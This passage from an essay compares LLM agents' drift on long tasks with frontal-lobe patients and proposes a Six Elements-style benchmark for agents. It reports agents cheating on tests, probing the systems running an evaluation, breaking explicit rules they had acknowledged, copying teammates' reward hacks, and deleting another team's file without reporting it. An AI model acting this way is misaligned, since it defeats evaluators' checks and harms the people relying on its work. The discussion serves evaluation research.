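Researchers can damage a working model and compare it with the intact version, much as a patient can be compared with their earlier self. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intact models answered a median of 8.5 out of 15 short questions correctly, while damaged models answered 4. Six of the 54 lesions made a model slightly better at these questions. Such experiments can show which parts of a model support a skill, but they can't explain why an undamaged agent drifts.

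It is better to compare an agent with the same model under other conditions. Such comparisons are easier with agents than with patients, because the Six Elements test is new to a patient only once. A researcher can start an agent afresh a thousand times, or copy it in the middle of a run and give each copy a different next step, as Ye did.

Memory also works differently in agents. A patient who repeats the rules correctly after 15 minutes has remembered them. An agent that does so may only be reading them, because they can stay in its context window throughout the task. If the scaffold has deleted the rules, the agent can't follow them however good its control is. In a patient, losing the rules this way would suggest amnesia rather than strategy application disorder.

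Some researchers think that a memory problem is the better diagnosis in general. *Position* (2026) compares the abilities that models lack with those of the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events. It argues that models lack episodic memory, the record of what happened and when. On this view, current models show little task-switching or inhibition because they hardly need either until they can keep track of work that outgrows their context, such as a year-long project. This fits Chen's deleted rules well, but it fits less well with an agent that has the goal and the whole record in its context and still doesn't sell its old shares.

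### When breaking a rule pays

Developers often train agents by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. If an attempt passes by cheating, training can reinforce the cheating, so an agent may break a rule because it has learned that doing so helps it pass. In contrast, a frontal patient who says "Samantha" in a fluency test that forbids names gains nothing by breaking the rule.

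In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each agent's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method and gives some of the rates below.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
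|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. All of these models are recent and capable, which suggests that building an agent from a language model doesn't necessarily lead to frequent cheating. How each company trains its models probably matters a great deal.

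Some of the cases Gray Swan counts may not be deliberate shortcuts. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It may have taken the quickest way to hit the target, or it may have failed to check who needed the file. An examiner following a patient round the shops would also find it hard to tell a shortcut from an oversight.

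Other evidence makes it less likely that agents generally break rules by oversight. The British government's AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. None of its tests prompted models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models had the rule in mind when they broke it, whereas Shallice and Burgess's account is that their patients broke rules because the rule did not come to mind at the right time.

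Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether instructions could stop this. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without any warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of cases, for instance by finding a published solution online. When they were given a list of forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. The 33.0% rate probably overstates rule-breaking, because no one had told the models that they couldn't search for the solution. The 8.5% rate is the fairer comparison with a patient who has read the rules.

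Under the strictest instructions, the models that still cheated switched from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. This suggests that they hadn't simply forgotten the rule, since someone who had forgotten it wouldn't look for another way round it. But the instructions increased cheating in four models, which we wouldn't expect if the models were simply weighing reward against risk.

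Imitation can also spread cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of agents from six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, from which they had little to gain, so they don't seem to have been simply pursuing a score. Their behaviour seems closer to that of the newer models that went along with another model's bad investments.

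The timing of the first-round cheating also weakens the comparison with patients. A rule should slip someone's mind more often after a delay, but a third of Vaid's agents cheated at the first opportunity. When an agent breaks a rule late in a long task, it is therefore worth checking whether it would have broken the same rule in the first minute.

### A Six Elements test for agents

The patients are a useful warning against judging agents by short tests, though they don't explain why agents fail. EVR's examiners drew the wrong conclusion from his many good scores. A company makes the same inference when it gives an agent a week's work because the agent does well on ten-minute problems. The research on patients also offers test designs that use easy tasks, so a failure can't be blamed on the difficulty of the individual tasks.

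Existing tests of agents have some of the parts needed for a Six Elements test. HORIZON joins several easy tasks into one, but the agent must finish them all, so it doesn't have to decide when to leave one incomplete. The vending machine business makes the agent choose what to do next, but nobody knows how it should divide its time. Ye's test has precise scoring and useful branches, but failed calls prompt the agent to switch. A Six Elements test for agents would combine a fixed budget, jobs that never run out, and a known best way to divide the budget.

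A test for agents could use six piles of easy items: two of sums, two of invoices to sort and two of short descriptions to write. The agent could do 60 items in all, but not two piles of the same kind back to back. The first ten items in each pile would earn the most points, so the best plan would be to do ten from each. The agent would have to ask to find out how much of its budget remained, just as patients in the Hotel Test have to check a clock that faces away from them.

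The Hotel Test's score carries over with a small change. If N is the total number of items and nᵢ the number from pile i, then

departure = (|n₁ − N/6| + |n₂ − N/6| + … + |n₆ − N/6|) / (5N/3)

Dividing by 5N/3, the worst possible total, puts runs of every length on a scale from 0 to 1. With 60 items, an agent that completes ten from each of the six piles scores 0. An agent that completes 20 from the first pile, ten from each of the next four and none from the last scores (10 + 10) / 100 = 0.2. An agent that never leaves the first pile scores 1.

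The researcher would then vary four things.

1. **Length.** Runs have 60, 600 or 6,000 items, and the points scale up so that an even split is always best. Every run needs only five switches, so length grows while the amount of switching stays the same.
2. **Cues.** In one version the agent gets no cue. In another, a message tells it when to change piles. In a third, a neutral marker appears at random moments, after a single explanation that it might be a useful reminder to think about current work and overall aims. In a fourth, the same marker appears but the agent has instructions to ignore it.
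3. **What remains in view.** The scaffold either keeps the rules word for word or replaces them with a summary.
4. **What a rule break earns.** Breaking the rule about order brings no extra points. Breaking a second rule, against opening a file of answers, brings many.

A researcher can test an agent's recall without disturbing the run by copying the agent at several points and asking only the copies to state the rules. This is impossible with a patient, because the question would remind the patient of the rules. Asking for a plan at the start, as in the Greenwich Test, also helps. So does giving the agent each job on its own first, as Everitt's group did, so that weak arithmetic isn't mistaken for weak control.

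The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | As runs get longer | Message to change piles | Neutral marker | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble starting a switch, as in the patients | Uneven split even in short runs | Evens out the split | Improves the split | Known |
| Poor planning | Uneven split already in the first plan | Evens out the split | Little effect | Known |
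| Constant chance of error per item | More wrong answers in total; even split | No effect | No effect | Known |
| Control that weakens as text accumulates | Later items and switches go wrong more often | Partial help | Partial help at most | Known, or partly confused |
| Deleted instructions | Failures begin once a summary omits a rule | Evens out the split; rule breaks continue | No effect | Lost |
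| Cheating for points | Agent breaks the profitable rule, even early on | No effect on cheating | No effect on cheating | Known |

Only the plan and the marker distinguish the first two explanations. An agent that writes "ten from each pile" and then does 40 sums has a problem carrying out its plan, whereas one that writes "finish the sums first" has a bad plan. A message to change piles would help both agents, but the neutral marker should mainly help the one that isn't following its good plan.

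The second rule helps separate losing track of the rules from breaking them for points. An agent that loses track would probably break the rule about order sometimes, even though that earns nothing. An agent that breaks rules to gain points would probably follow that rule but open the answer file. Some agents may have both faults, and the rate at which they break each rule would then show which fault is more common.

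The test needs about 93 runs in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%. The investment experiments by Menon's group had ten. Healthy people and frontal patients should also take the 60-item version, since at four items a minute it would last 15 minutes, the same as the original. Without their scores, no one could tell whether an agent's score of 0.2 is abnormal.

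Vazquez's results suggest that researchers should disguise the test, because current models have probably read about Six Elements. Researchers also have to decide whether to allow tools. An agent that can run code might write a ten-line program that works through the piles in the ideal order and get a perfect score. That would be a pass for someone choosing an agent to do a job, but to learn whether the model can keep track of its own intentions, a researcher would also have to run the test without code.

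The best agents of late 2026 might pass even then. An agent can work out the whole plan with one good calculation at the start, and a model that reasons before each step may keep count as it goes. If so, a task with six piles and a few rules would be too easy for them, and researchers would need something closer to the Multiple Errands Test, where the agent discovers that a pen is missing only after it has left the stationer's.
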